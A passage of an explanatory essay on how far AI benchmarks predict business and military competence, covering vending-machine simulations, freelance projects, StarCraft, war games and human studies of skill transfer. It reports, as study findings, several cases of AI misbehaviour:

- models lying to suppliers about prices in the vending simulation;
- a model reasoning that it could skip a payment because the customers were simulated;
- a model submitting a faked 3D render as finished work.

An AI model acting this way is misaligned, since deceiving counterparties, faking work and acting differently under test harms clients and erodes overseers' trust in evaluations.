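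The five models with a chess rating come in the same order on both tests, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The match is fragile because Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol are $9 apart, while the margin of error on Sol's balance is more than $1,300. The Princeton team's much higher chess rating for Sol would also put it above GPT-6 Astra in chess and break the match. Newer models tend to be better at both tests, as with Olympiad medals and research. GPT-5.5, whose chess rating was below that of a program that moves at random, still turned $500 into about $7,500.

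Combining many tests doesn't remove the difficulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability in October 2026. Yet Astra made 68% more money than Opus 5.5 running the vending machine.

### What a vending machine leaves out

The machine in the original simulation had 12 slots, and its manager had no staff, investors or long-term projects, so the test left out most of the work of running a company. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of online shops and a supermarket, but these cover only retail. Competition alone changes the results. When Andon Labs put three models' machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, compared with $14,428 on its own.

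A simulator may also reward behaviour that would be costly outside the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced prices. In another run it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched the invented price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

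Real suppliers sometimes fall for this too, but they talk to each other and can sue. The instructions tell the model that only its final bank balance counts, which may encourage such tactics. Lying isn't necessary for a good score, since Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra never lied. But two models could finish with the same balance and still behave very differently as employees.

Models can also recognise the test. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has a set price sensitivity and base level of sales. Unusually, this contamination may have lowered the score. Fable treated a supplier's collapse as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It also placed small orders at poor prices, though Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the result. In slides from a talk posted by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs describes Fable 5 reasoning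 that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated.

So a good balance is weak evidence that a model could run a company, while a bad one is somewhat stronger evidence that the same model couldn't do so on its own, because a company also needs its bills paid and its orders tracked. However, a large company has accountants and approval rules to catch a manager's mistakes, and Claudius improved when Anthropic gave it some similar checks.

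### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of work. It tests whether AI agents can complete 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

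The best system completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The comparison isn't quite equal, because Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and the other two had $50. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining ones.

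Part of the improvement came from the software around the models. A second agent now inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for correction. AI judges couldn't replace the human ones, and they rated GPT-5.5's success nearly three times too high. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished object, and only someone who opened the 3D file could tell it was fake.

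The index and the vending machine rank models differently. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5 on the freelance projects but much worse at running the machine. Epoch AI found a similar mismatch when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65%, although Astra had made almost three times as much money as Fable 5.1 from its vending machine. Epoch AI later tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

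## Strategy games and war games as evidence of military command

According to the optimistic argument, a system with general reasoning could also command an army. Andon Labs could test shopkeeping directly by giving a model a shop, but researchers have to test command indirectly because nobody will give a model an army. Shannon hoped that techniques from chess would help with simplified military decisions, and Linguistic Geometry, which grew out of Botvinnik's program, had modest results in simulated battles. Researchers have since tried video games, war games and planning exercises.

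### AlphaStar and the speed of its clicks

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, so a player who acts faster gets more done. Players can see enemy units only when their own are nearby, which is a simple version of the fog of war that Marcus doubted language models could handle.

DeepMind limited how often AlphaStar, its neural network that plays StarCraft II, could act. A player who can give hundreds of precise orders a minute can pull each damaged unit out of a battle just before it dies, and may win with a mediocre plan. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's paper on AlphaStar, argues that the game's designers had human limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game.

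In January 2019 an early version of AlphaStar played two of the world's top professionals and won every game except the last. Critics soon said the limits on it were too loose. Aleksi Pietikäinen's analysis, summarised in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, found that AlphaStar had made more than 1,000 actions per minute, or about 17 per second, for five seconds at a time. For fractions of a second, the rate exceeded 1,500 per minute.

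Pietikäinen suspected that the cause was imitation. StarCraft players often click the same order many times, which raises their action count without achieving anything. DeepMind (2019) first trained AlphaStar to copy human games. According to Boing Boing, Pietikäinen's theory was that AlphaStar also learned the useless clicks and could not unlearn them. An action limit loose enough to allow those clicks would also allow bursts of useful ones. One reply was that repeated clicks are harmless, so the criticism holds only if AlphaStar used the extra allowance for useful orders.

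The early version of AlphaStar could also see more of the map at once than a person, who sees one part at a time and has to move the camera. A reader commenting on Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* (2019) pointed out that AlphaStar had to manage a camera only in the last game, which it lost. A single loss isn't enough to show that the camera made the difference.

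DeepMind then tightened both limits with help from the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch, according to Boing Boing's *AI plays StarCraft II at "Grandmaster" level* (2019). AlphaStar now had to use a camera, and Packt's *DeepMind AI's AlphaStar achieves Grandmaster level in StarCraft II with 99.8% efficiency* reports that it could make only 22 non-duplicated actions every five seconds. At its fastest, the early version had made more than 80 actions in that time, though some were probably duplicates.

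Under these conditions AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, StarCraft II's top league, with all three of the game's races. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*, it ranked above 99.8% of players. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* put it in the top 0.15% of Europe's 90,000 players, or about 135 people, but said it couldn't beat the very best. An expert quoted by Garisto (2019) thought it was not close to world-champion level.

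The restriction mostly worked. AlphaStar's peak rate of action was well below that of human players, so faster clicking can't explain its rank. However, the restriction didn't limit precision, and 22 precise clicks may achieve more than 40 by a tired person. It is also unclear how much the early version relied on speed, because the later version had a harder task. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the move from the January matches to the full game as a much greater challenge.

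Even under a perfectly fair limit, AlphaStar's results would show only that it was good at StarCraft strategy. Like DeepMind's search-free chess network, it can only play one game.

### Language models that write the player

StarSkirmish Bench tests general language models on an older game, StarCraft: Brood War. Each model has one hour, without web search, to write a program that plays for it, and can run practice games and read the logs during that time. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports results for nine models, with five attempts each. Every finished program played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of which were competitive programs written by people.

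GPT-6 Astra came first in October 2026, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed, each winning between 37% and 39% of its games. But GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games against three of the strongest human-written programs. McPheeters accepts that the one-hour limit partly explains this low win rate.

The number of practice games a model played against strong opponents best predicted its score. The top three models started these games early, while their own programs were still losing. Choosing to learn from games they would probably lose shows some judgement, though Fable 5.1 did nearly as well as Gemini 4 Argon by practising almost entirely against weaker programs.

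Much of the test is programming, because a good plan fails if the code for it doesn't work. McPheeters (2026) wrote in the first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* that the test captured "meaningful long term reasoning" and noted strong correlations with four coding tests. Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra in that version but fell behind three weeks later, after McPheeters changed the scoring, the reasoning settings and the software through which the models worked.

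### What games do well

The best argument for games is that they isolate planning against an opponent who is trying to defeat the plan. Researchers can also replay a game thousands of times, swap the sides and change one condition at a time, which is impossible with a war.

Other games include some of what chess leaves out. Poker has hidden cards and bluffing. In social deduction games such as Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest, so everyone has to judge who is lying. Google's Game Arena has included both poker and Werewolf. In the board game Diplomacy, players must form alliances with people who may betray them. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues note in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) that specialised AI systems had already beaten professionals at poker and reached human level at Diplomacy.

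In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write poker programs for six-player tournaments. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The top models tended to write balanced or aggressive programs, while those from lower-ranked models played more defensively. These results are useful evidence about how models handle risk and hidden information.

Poker players know which cards are in the deck, even if they don't know who holds them. A commander may not know that the enemy has a new weapon, or that an ally is about to leave the war. A system that does well at several games like poker has shown more than a chess program has, but its skills may still depend on fixed rules.

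### How much skill can make up for numbers

StarCraft's designers carefully balanced the game to make competition fair, as AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains. Armies seldom meet on equal terms, so a good record in balanced games does not show how much a brilliant commander could do with a smaller force.

One online experiment tried to measure this by having a person play chess against Stockfish, which started with pieces missing. Some readers concluded that extra intelligence has diminishing returns in war, and that even a perfect general would lose to a mediocre one with a moderately larger army.

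A critic objected that Stockfish is untrained for playing without its queen from the start, because it would never lose its queen in the opening of a normal game, while the human opponent can play as usual. On this view, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the handicap that skill can overcome, and a specially trained engine might overcome a larger one. The critic suggested putting engines on both sides and measuring how much extra thinking time makes up for a missing piece.

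Another participant replied that most positions without a queen can occur in ordinary chess, and that Stockfish must be able to evaluate bad positions to avoid them. This is true, but knowing that a position is lost is different from knowing how to trick a weak opponent into throwing away a win. The objection seems right about the size of the effect, though it doesn't refute the basic point that a large enough material advantage beats any amount of skill.

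How large a numerical disadvantage a commander's skill can overcome also depends on the situation. In a simple model of combat called Lanchester's square law, two forces with equally effective soldiers fight until one is destroyed. The larger force is left with √(A² − B²) soldiers, where A is its starting size and B is the smaller force's. If 150 soldiers fight 200, all 150 die and about 132 of the enemy survive. But if the commander of the 150 can catch the 200 in two separate groups of 100, the 150 beat the first group with about 112 left, and the second with 50 left. The same plan fails with 140 soldiers, because about 98 would survive the first fight and then lose to the second group of 100.

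Whether a commander gets such a chance depends on terrain, surprise and the enemy's mistakes. Skilled leaders can also find allies or build more weapons, while a chess player's only way to gain material is to promote a pawn. So chess can show that skill and resources trade off, but not the rate at which they do so in war.

### A crisis near Taiwan

In a war game, people play decision-makers in an imagined conflict. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds to play in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis in which many small Chinese militia boats confronted a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to recommend a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

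The researchers gave the same briefing to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model wrote a discussion among the members of an imaginary team and then listed the team's choices. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The weakest model matched the experts best, but it was more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels. The game was designed to have no best action, so closely matching the experts doesn't show good judgement.

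The discussions were also much less realistic than the choices. The imaginary advisers rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the actions chosen. The models often reached the experts' choices without anything like the experts' arguments, which is another reason to be wary of inferring a model's method from its score.

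Lamparth and colleagues concluded that decision-makers should be cautious about using models as direct substitutes for human advice. They expected later models to write better discussions, and the three models they tested are now obsolete.

### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), newer models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, and each model played one of these against a copy of itself. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had decided.

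The table leaves the games against copies out of the wins but includes them in the nuclear figures.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but two of those cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

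Payne concluded that the models reasoned in sophisticated ways about deception, credibility and their opponents' beliefs. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than announced once it approached nuclear use. GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline and far more aggressive with one, so Payne warned that a model may look safe in one setting and behave dangerously in another. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

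The rules also rewarded escalation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated more, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear fighting damaged both sides' forces, but a restrained player would steadily lose ground to an aggressive one. The models could learn this from the results of earlier turns. Their win rates therefore partly measure willingness to escalate, and their nuclear use may have been a sensible response to the scoring. No people played the game, so we don't know whether people would have done the same.

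Multiple-choice questions gave very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models each of its questions about nuclear policy five times. In the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although the most aggressive one threatened to use them in 22% of its answers.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Payne counted nuclear use per game and Jensen and colleagues counted it per answer, which explains some of the gap between their results. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, roughly the average length in Payne's study. The actual rates in Payne's study were more than twice that. Payne's scoring and the pressure of an escalating opponent probably explain much of the rest of the gap.

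The multiple-choice answers were not stable either. The answer was the same in all five attempts on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked the same question twice could get opposite advice.

### Why command is harder to validate than business

Command in war is harder to assess than shop management, where accounts show within months whether a manager is making money. Wars are rare and differ greatly from each other, and nobody assigns commanders to them at random. The study of doctors' exam scores used about 61,000 hospital stays, but no comparable record exists for generals. Payne points out that nuclear weapons have existed for only 80 years and have never been used in a crisis between great powers. Even that record may make restraint look more reliable than it is, because it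 contains only crises that ended without nuclear use.

War games don't supply the missing evidence of military command, because their designers don't build them to predict wars. A war game can be useful if it helps officers notice an option or a danger they had missed, even if nothing like its scenario ever happens. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to grade against and no human answers for comparison. Matching experts is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because the experts have never fought a nuclear war.

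Games also leave out much of military command. StarCraft units obey instantly, while real subordinates may be exhausted, misunderstand an order or report bad news late. In Payne's simulation, a leader's decision takes effect at once, apart from the random accidents, and nobody has to move fuel or ammunition to carry it out. A real enemy can also feed a commander false information for months before a battle.

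A good result in any of these games is therefore weak evidence that a system could command an army. One way to apply Kane's approach is to test the assumptions one at a time, starting with tasks that officers already do and others can check.

### Tests of military planning

One of those tasks is mission analysis, in which a military staff reads the orders and intelligence and works out what the problem is before proposing a plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 language models ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. An AI judge graded the models' briefs on 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by experts. The researchers had first compared the judge's verdicts with those of four trained planners.

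The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that the model had to infer. About six in ten of the missed points were left out entirely. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners", which would be little use to a staff arranging bases and supplies.

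The models also described the current situation better than they anticipated the decisions the commander would then have to make. This test comes closer to measuring command than a StarCraft ranking does, but it has no human score for comparison because a planning team needs a week or more to write one such brief. The grading standard is also uncertain, because the four planners who graded the same 190 items split evenly on 26 of them.

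The US Air Force has compared AI tools with people in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, AI tools produced ten plans for an air attack in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes. However, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all the AI plans would have worked. The third experiment used a wider range of problems. In an official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those from human staff, who took about 19 minutes.

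This comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical people, and the test conditions favoured them too. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The staff also had to work without the classified networks and data they normally use, so they were taking a restricted test. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the staff sometimes forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it so that its software could use it.

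The result is still good evidence that software can quickly produce workable options when someone has prepared the data. But Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force describes generating options as one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

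## Whether skill in one domain predicts skill in another

People often treat a skill that is easy to measure, such as chess, as a sign of skills that are harder to measure, such as military command. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference in humans for over a century, often with chess players, because chess has an objective rating system.

The inference from skill in one domain to skill in another may rest on correlation (people who are good at chess tend to be good at other things) or on transfer (learning chess makes people better at other things). A correlation doesn't show transfer. For example, people with large vocabularies probably know more history than most, but memorising a dictionary wouldn't teach anyone much history.

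### Chess skill and intelligence tests

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. On average, chess skill correlated at 0.24 with cognitive ability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was almost the same for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, mental speed and general knowledge.

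Chess skill and cognitive ability are related, but only weakly. If we divided people into a better and a worse half at chess, about 58% of the better half would be above average in cognitive ability, compared with 42% of the worse half. Numerical ability had the strongest correlation with chess skill, at 0.35. The correlation for visual and spatial ability was only 0.13, which is surprising for a board game.

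The correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning was 0.32 among young people but 0.11 among adults, and 0.32 among unranked players but 0.14 among ranked ones. Burgoyne and colleagues couldn't tell whether age, skill or the type of measurement caused the difference, because the adults were all ranked players and most of the young people were not. The studies also measured skill differently, using ratings for ranked players and mostly a chess test for the others. One possible explanation is that ability matters most to beginners, while experts rely on what they have learned about chess.

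Ranked players also differ less from one another in strength, which lowers any correlation. The standard deviation of their ratings, a measure of spread, averaged 148 points in the ranked samples, compared with 200 for the rating system. By the usual formula, narrowing the spread that much would reduce a correlation of 0.32 to about 0.24. This could explain some of the drop to 0.14, but probably not all.

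The relationship is even weaker when chess skill is used to predict practical performance. Suppose cognitive ability has a correlation of 0.5 with success in some job, and chess skill is related to success only through cognitive ability. Chess skill then has a correlation of 0.24 × 0.5, or 0.12, with success in the job. An employer who hired by chess rating would do only slightly better than one who hired at random.

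### Chess lessons and schoolwork

Chess lessons in schools provide a direct test of transfer. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that children who took them scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher than other children on tests of schoolwork and cognitive skills, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. The evidence seemed plentiful, since their *Beyond the 64 Squares* had found 24 suitable studies with 5,221 participants.

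However, nearly all the studies compared the chess pupils with pupils who had no new activity. Children may do better for a while after starting anything new, because they enjoy it and expect to improve. To allow for this, researchers can use an active control group, which spends the same time on a different new activity. The only chess study in the 2017 review with such a group found a gain of just 0.10.

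The measured benefit of other kinds of training depends heavily on the control group. Music lessons appeared to raise children's scores by 0.25 standard deviations compared with doing nothing new, but by only 0.03 compared with another activity. For exercises in working memory (holding information in mind during a task), the gains were 0.18 and 0.05. The memory exercises did improve performance on other memory tasks, by about 0.45 compared with either kind of control group. Skill therefore seems to carry over to closely related tasks (near transfer) but hardly at all to distant ones (far transfer).

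In a later review, *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) estimated the far-transfer effect of chess at 0.01 after correcting for unpublished studies and counting only active control groups. That estimate is based on three samples, and they acknowledge that there are still too few good studies of chess.

The largest trial reached a similar conclusion. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) found no evidence that chess lessons affected mathematics, reading or science scores among more than 4,000 children in England. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, an experienced player gave 30 hours of lessons, and the researchers measured attainment a year after the lessons ended. A brief improvement could have faded by then, and years of serious study might have more effect than 30 hours. Still, the trial is strong evidence against lasting benefits from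 the amount of chess a school is likely to teach.

Researchers may have looked for transfer between activities that were too different. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, argue that skill carries over only between activities that share mental steps, and that chess shares few with reading. They compared 25 strong players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students on tasks that seemed closer to chess.

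One task was the Tower of London, a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi in which the solver moves balls between pegs to match a target. The chess players solved 98% of these problems and the students 72%. Another task used questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The chess players got 69% of such questions right and the students 25%.

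These differences are large, but they are correlational. Playing chess may have taught the players to plan and to distrust their first idea, or people who already did both may have been more likely to become strong players. Campitelli and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't determine which.

### Reasoning backwards for money

Chess players often work backwards from a position they want. Economists have tested whether chess players also reason backwards in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The first player can stop, taking $4 and leaving the other $1. If the first player continues, the second can take $8 and leave $2. The sums keep growing until the sixth turn, when the second player can take $128 and leave $32, or continue and receive $64 while the first player gets $256.

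A selfish second player would stop on the sixth turn to take $128 instead of $64. A first player who expects this should stop on the fifth turn to take $64 instead of $32. The same argument applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should stop immediately with $4, but very few people do.

Chess players seemed to be an exception. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, found that 69% of them stopped immediately, as did every grandmaster. causal-methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching exercise using the study's data, counts 211 games and 26 grandmasters, and reports that 7.5% of students stopped immediately. Chess seemed to have taught people a way of reasoning that they could use elsewhere.

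In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. Only 3.9% of the players who moved first stopped immediately, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did.

They also had the same people play a game that tests backward reasoning more directly. In Race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 is certain to win, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99, and the player can reach 100 from any of those. By the same logic, a player who brings the total to 80 can get to 90, and so on back to 10. The second player can therefore always win by adding 10 minus whatever number the first player just added.

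In 57% of the games, a player reached 10 and made no mistake after that. The researchers also tried a version that allowed numbers from 1 to 10. In this version, a player can always make two successive moves add up to 11, so the winning totals are 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and the first player wins by starting with 1. Only 13% of the games followed this pattern. In an earlier experiment, people did about equally well at a similar game that took fewer steps of reasoning, with 14% solving it on the first move.

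Fifteen players never missed a winning move in either version. They could reason backwards, yet in ten opportunities none of them stopped the centipede game on the first turn. First players who continued earned an average of $44.85, compared with $4 for stopping. One grandmaster said that he would have stopped against an enemy, but that he trusted another chess player.

Stopping early therefore depends on what a player expects from the opponent as well as on backward reasoning. An experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij supports this. When students played against chess players instead of other students, immediate stopping became ten times as common, although facing a chess player is very unlikely to have improved their logic. It is still unclear why chess players behaved so differently in the two studies.

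The races show more clearly how far the skill carries over. Allowing one extra number made the pattern harder to see, and the success rate fell by more than three-quarters. But practice on the easier version helped. Among pairs who had already played it, nearly 30% of the harder games had a solution by the total of 12, about twice the rate among the other pairs. This is again near transfer, since the two games have almost the same rules.

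### A common factor in benchmark scores

People's scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively with each other, typically at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists use factor analysis to explain such correlations by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. If a single factor accounts for the correlations, each test's correlation with that factor is called its loading, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

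For example, if tests of mathematics, law and programming have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation should be 0.72 between mathematics and law, 0.63 between mathematics and programming, and 0.56 between law and programming. In practice, researchers start with the correlations and look for the loadings that best reproduce them.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied this method to language models' scores on 12 tests. The researchers began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but reduced the sample to 591 because many were slightly altered copies of others. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others, and the analysis found a strong general factor. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, though the gains shrank as size increased.

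Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. Their choice of tests makes this hard to decide. They counted arithmetic word problems and a test of choosing the most likely ending to an everyday scene as measures of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But a model may have seen many similar problems in training.

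### Other explanations for the factor

Kearns argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 kinds of puzzle, the average correlation between puzzles was 0.64. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the puzzles' shared variation and rose with the number of parameters. When Kearns used a statistical model that allowed for size and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow, three main factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

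Some of Kearns's other results weaken this conclusion. Kearns still found an average correlation of 0.48 after removing the effect of size from every score. An analysis that used the S-shaped curve but ignored size also produced three main factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor whether or not the analysis allowed for size.

Size also doesn't rule out general reasoning as an explanation, since larger models may score higher because they reason better. Shared training data is a stronger alternative explanation. A developer who collects more text usually gets more law, chemistry and computer code together. Scores in all three subjects will then rise, even if learning law doesn't improve a model's chemistry. A company with a large budget may also train its models for every popular benchmark, and contamination may raise scores on several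 benchmarks at once.

As with Olympiad proofs, the best test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that one gets extra chemistry in place of some miscellaneous text. If the extra chemistry also improved that copy's law scores, that would be evidence of transfer. Correlations from finished models can't provide such evidence, just as the correlation between chess and intelligence couldn't show the effect of chess lessons.

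Epoch AI's index of general capability combines many benchmarks into a single scale and adjusts for their difficulty. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. However, the index assumes that one number can usefully summarise a model, so it can't show that this number measures general reasoning.

Even a strong common factor may be little help in choosing between the best models. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.9 across all models, old and new, but the leading models' scores on one test have only a quarter of the full spread. Among those models alone, the correlation falls to about 0.46. This may partly explain why the leading models ranked so differently on Humanity's Last Exam and at running a vending machine.

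### Training a language model on games

Unlike DeepMind's search-free chess network, a language model trained on a game might be able to apply its skill to other problems, because it can use the same written reasoning on them.

*SPIRAL* (2025) reported that a small Qwen model improved on mathematics tests after training on simple games that it played against itself, including Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. The games contained no mathematics problems, yet the model improved more than a copy trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. The researchers suggested that it had learned habits useful in both domains, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

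This looks like the far transfer that psychologists failed to find in children. But the model had not yet had the usual training in answering questions, so some of the gain may have come from learning to set out its answers properly or from using mathematics it had already learned. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that another Qwen model became much better at mathematics even when researchers rewarded its answers at random, while models from other families gained little or nothing.

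A copy of the language model that plays the same games for random rewards can serve as an active control group. If the copy improves as much at mathematics as the original, the strategy the original learned in the games can't be the cause. Repeating the experiment with larger models from several companies would also help, because a method that helps a small, partly trained model may not help one that has already had extensive training in mathematics.

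### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet proposed separating general ability from training by distinguishing intelligence from skill. Skill is how well a system does a task. Intelligence, in Chollet's sense, is how efficiently the system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. A developer with enough data can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

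DeepMind's chess network trained on 10 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000, less than 1% of that number. A grandmaster and the network may play blitz equally well, but the grandmaster needed far less experience of chess and so did better by Chollet's measure.

Learning efficiency is harder to compare for language models, because few outsiders know what is in their training data and a person also brings years of everyday experience to a new task. Efficiency may also matter little to an employer, since a surgeon who took twice as long as others to learn an operation may now do it just as well. Learning speed becomes important when the work keeps changing, as it does for anyone running a company or an army.

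Chollet designed a test called ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI, to measure this kind of intelligence. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. A harder set followed in 2025. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games that the player has to figure out by playing.

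Language models did badly on the original ARC-AGI puzzles for years, but they no longer do badly on ARC-AGI tests in general. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved between requests. The early failures were not proof that language models could never handle unfamiliar problems.

A near-perfect score doesn't show how much related practice a model had. Developers can write thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and its score then reflects skill at that type of game as well as the ability to learn. To measure learning in Chollet's sense, testers would need to keep introducing new kinds of task and record how quickly each system improves.

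### How far a score narrows the prediction

We can use the correlation between a test and an outcome to predict one model's outcome from its test score, and to calculate how uncertain that prediction is. If the two are jointly normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages, a model that scores z on the test has an expected outcome of r × z, where r is the correlation. Actual outcomes vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

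A model that scores 2 standard deviations above average on the test is in about the top 2%. If the correlation between test and outcome is 0.6, the model's expected outcome is 1.2 standard deviations above average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 around that value. The outcome then has a 95% chance of falling between about 0.4 standard deviations below average and 2.8 above. The table also shows correlations of 0.24, the figure for chess skill and cognitive ability in people, and 0.42, from the training example below.

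| Correlation between test and outcome | Expected outcome | 95% range | Chance of an above-average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 to 2.8 | 93% |
| 0.42 | 0.8 | −0.9 to 2.6 | 83% |
| 0.24 | 0.5 | −1.4 to 2.4 | 69% |

If the correlation between scores in two domains is 0.6, a model with an excellent score in one will very probably score above average in the other, but this could be by a little or a lot. If the correlation is 0.24, the model has nearly a one-in-three chance of scoring below average in the second domain. Both correlations are only illustrations.

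Training a model for the test makes its score a worse predictor of its work. Suppose this training raised one model's score from 1 to 2 without improving its work. Its expected outcome would still be 0.6, but anyone who didn't know about the training would predict 1.2.

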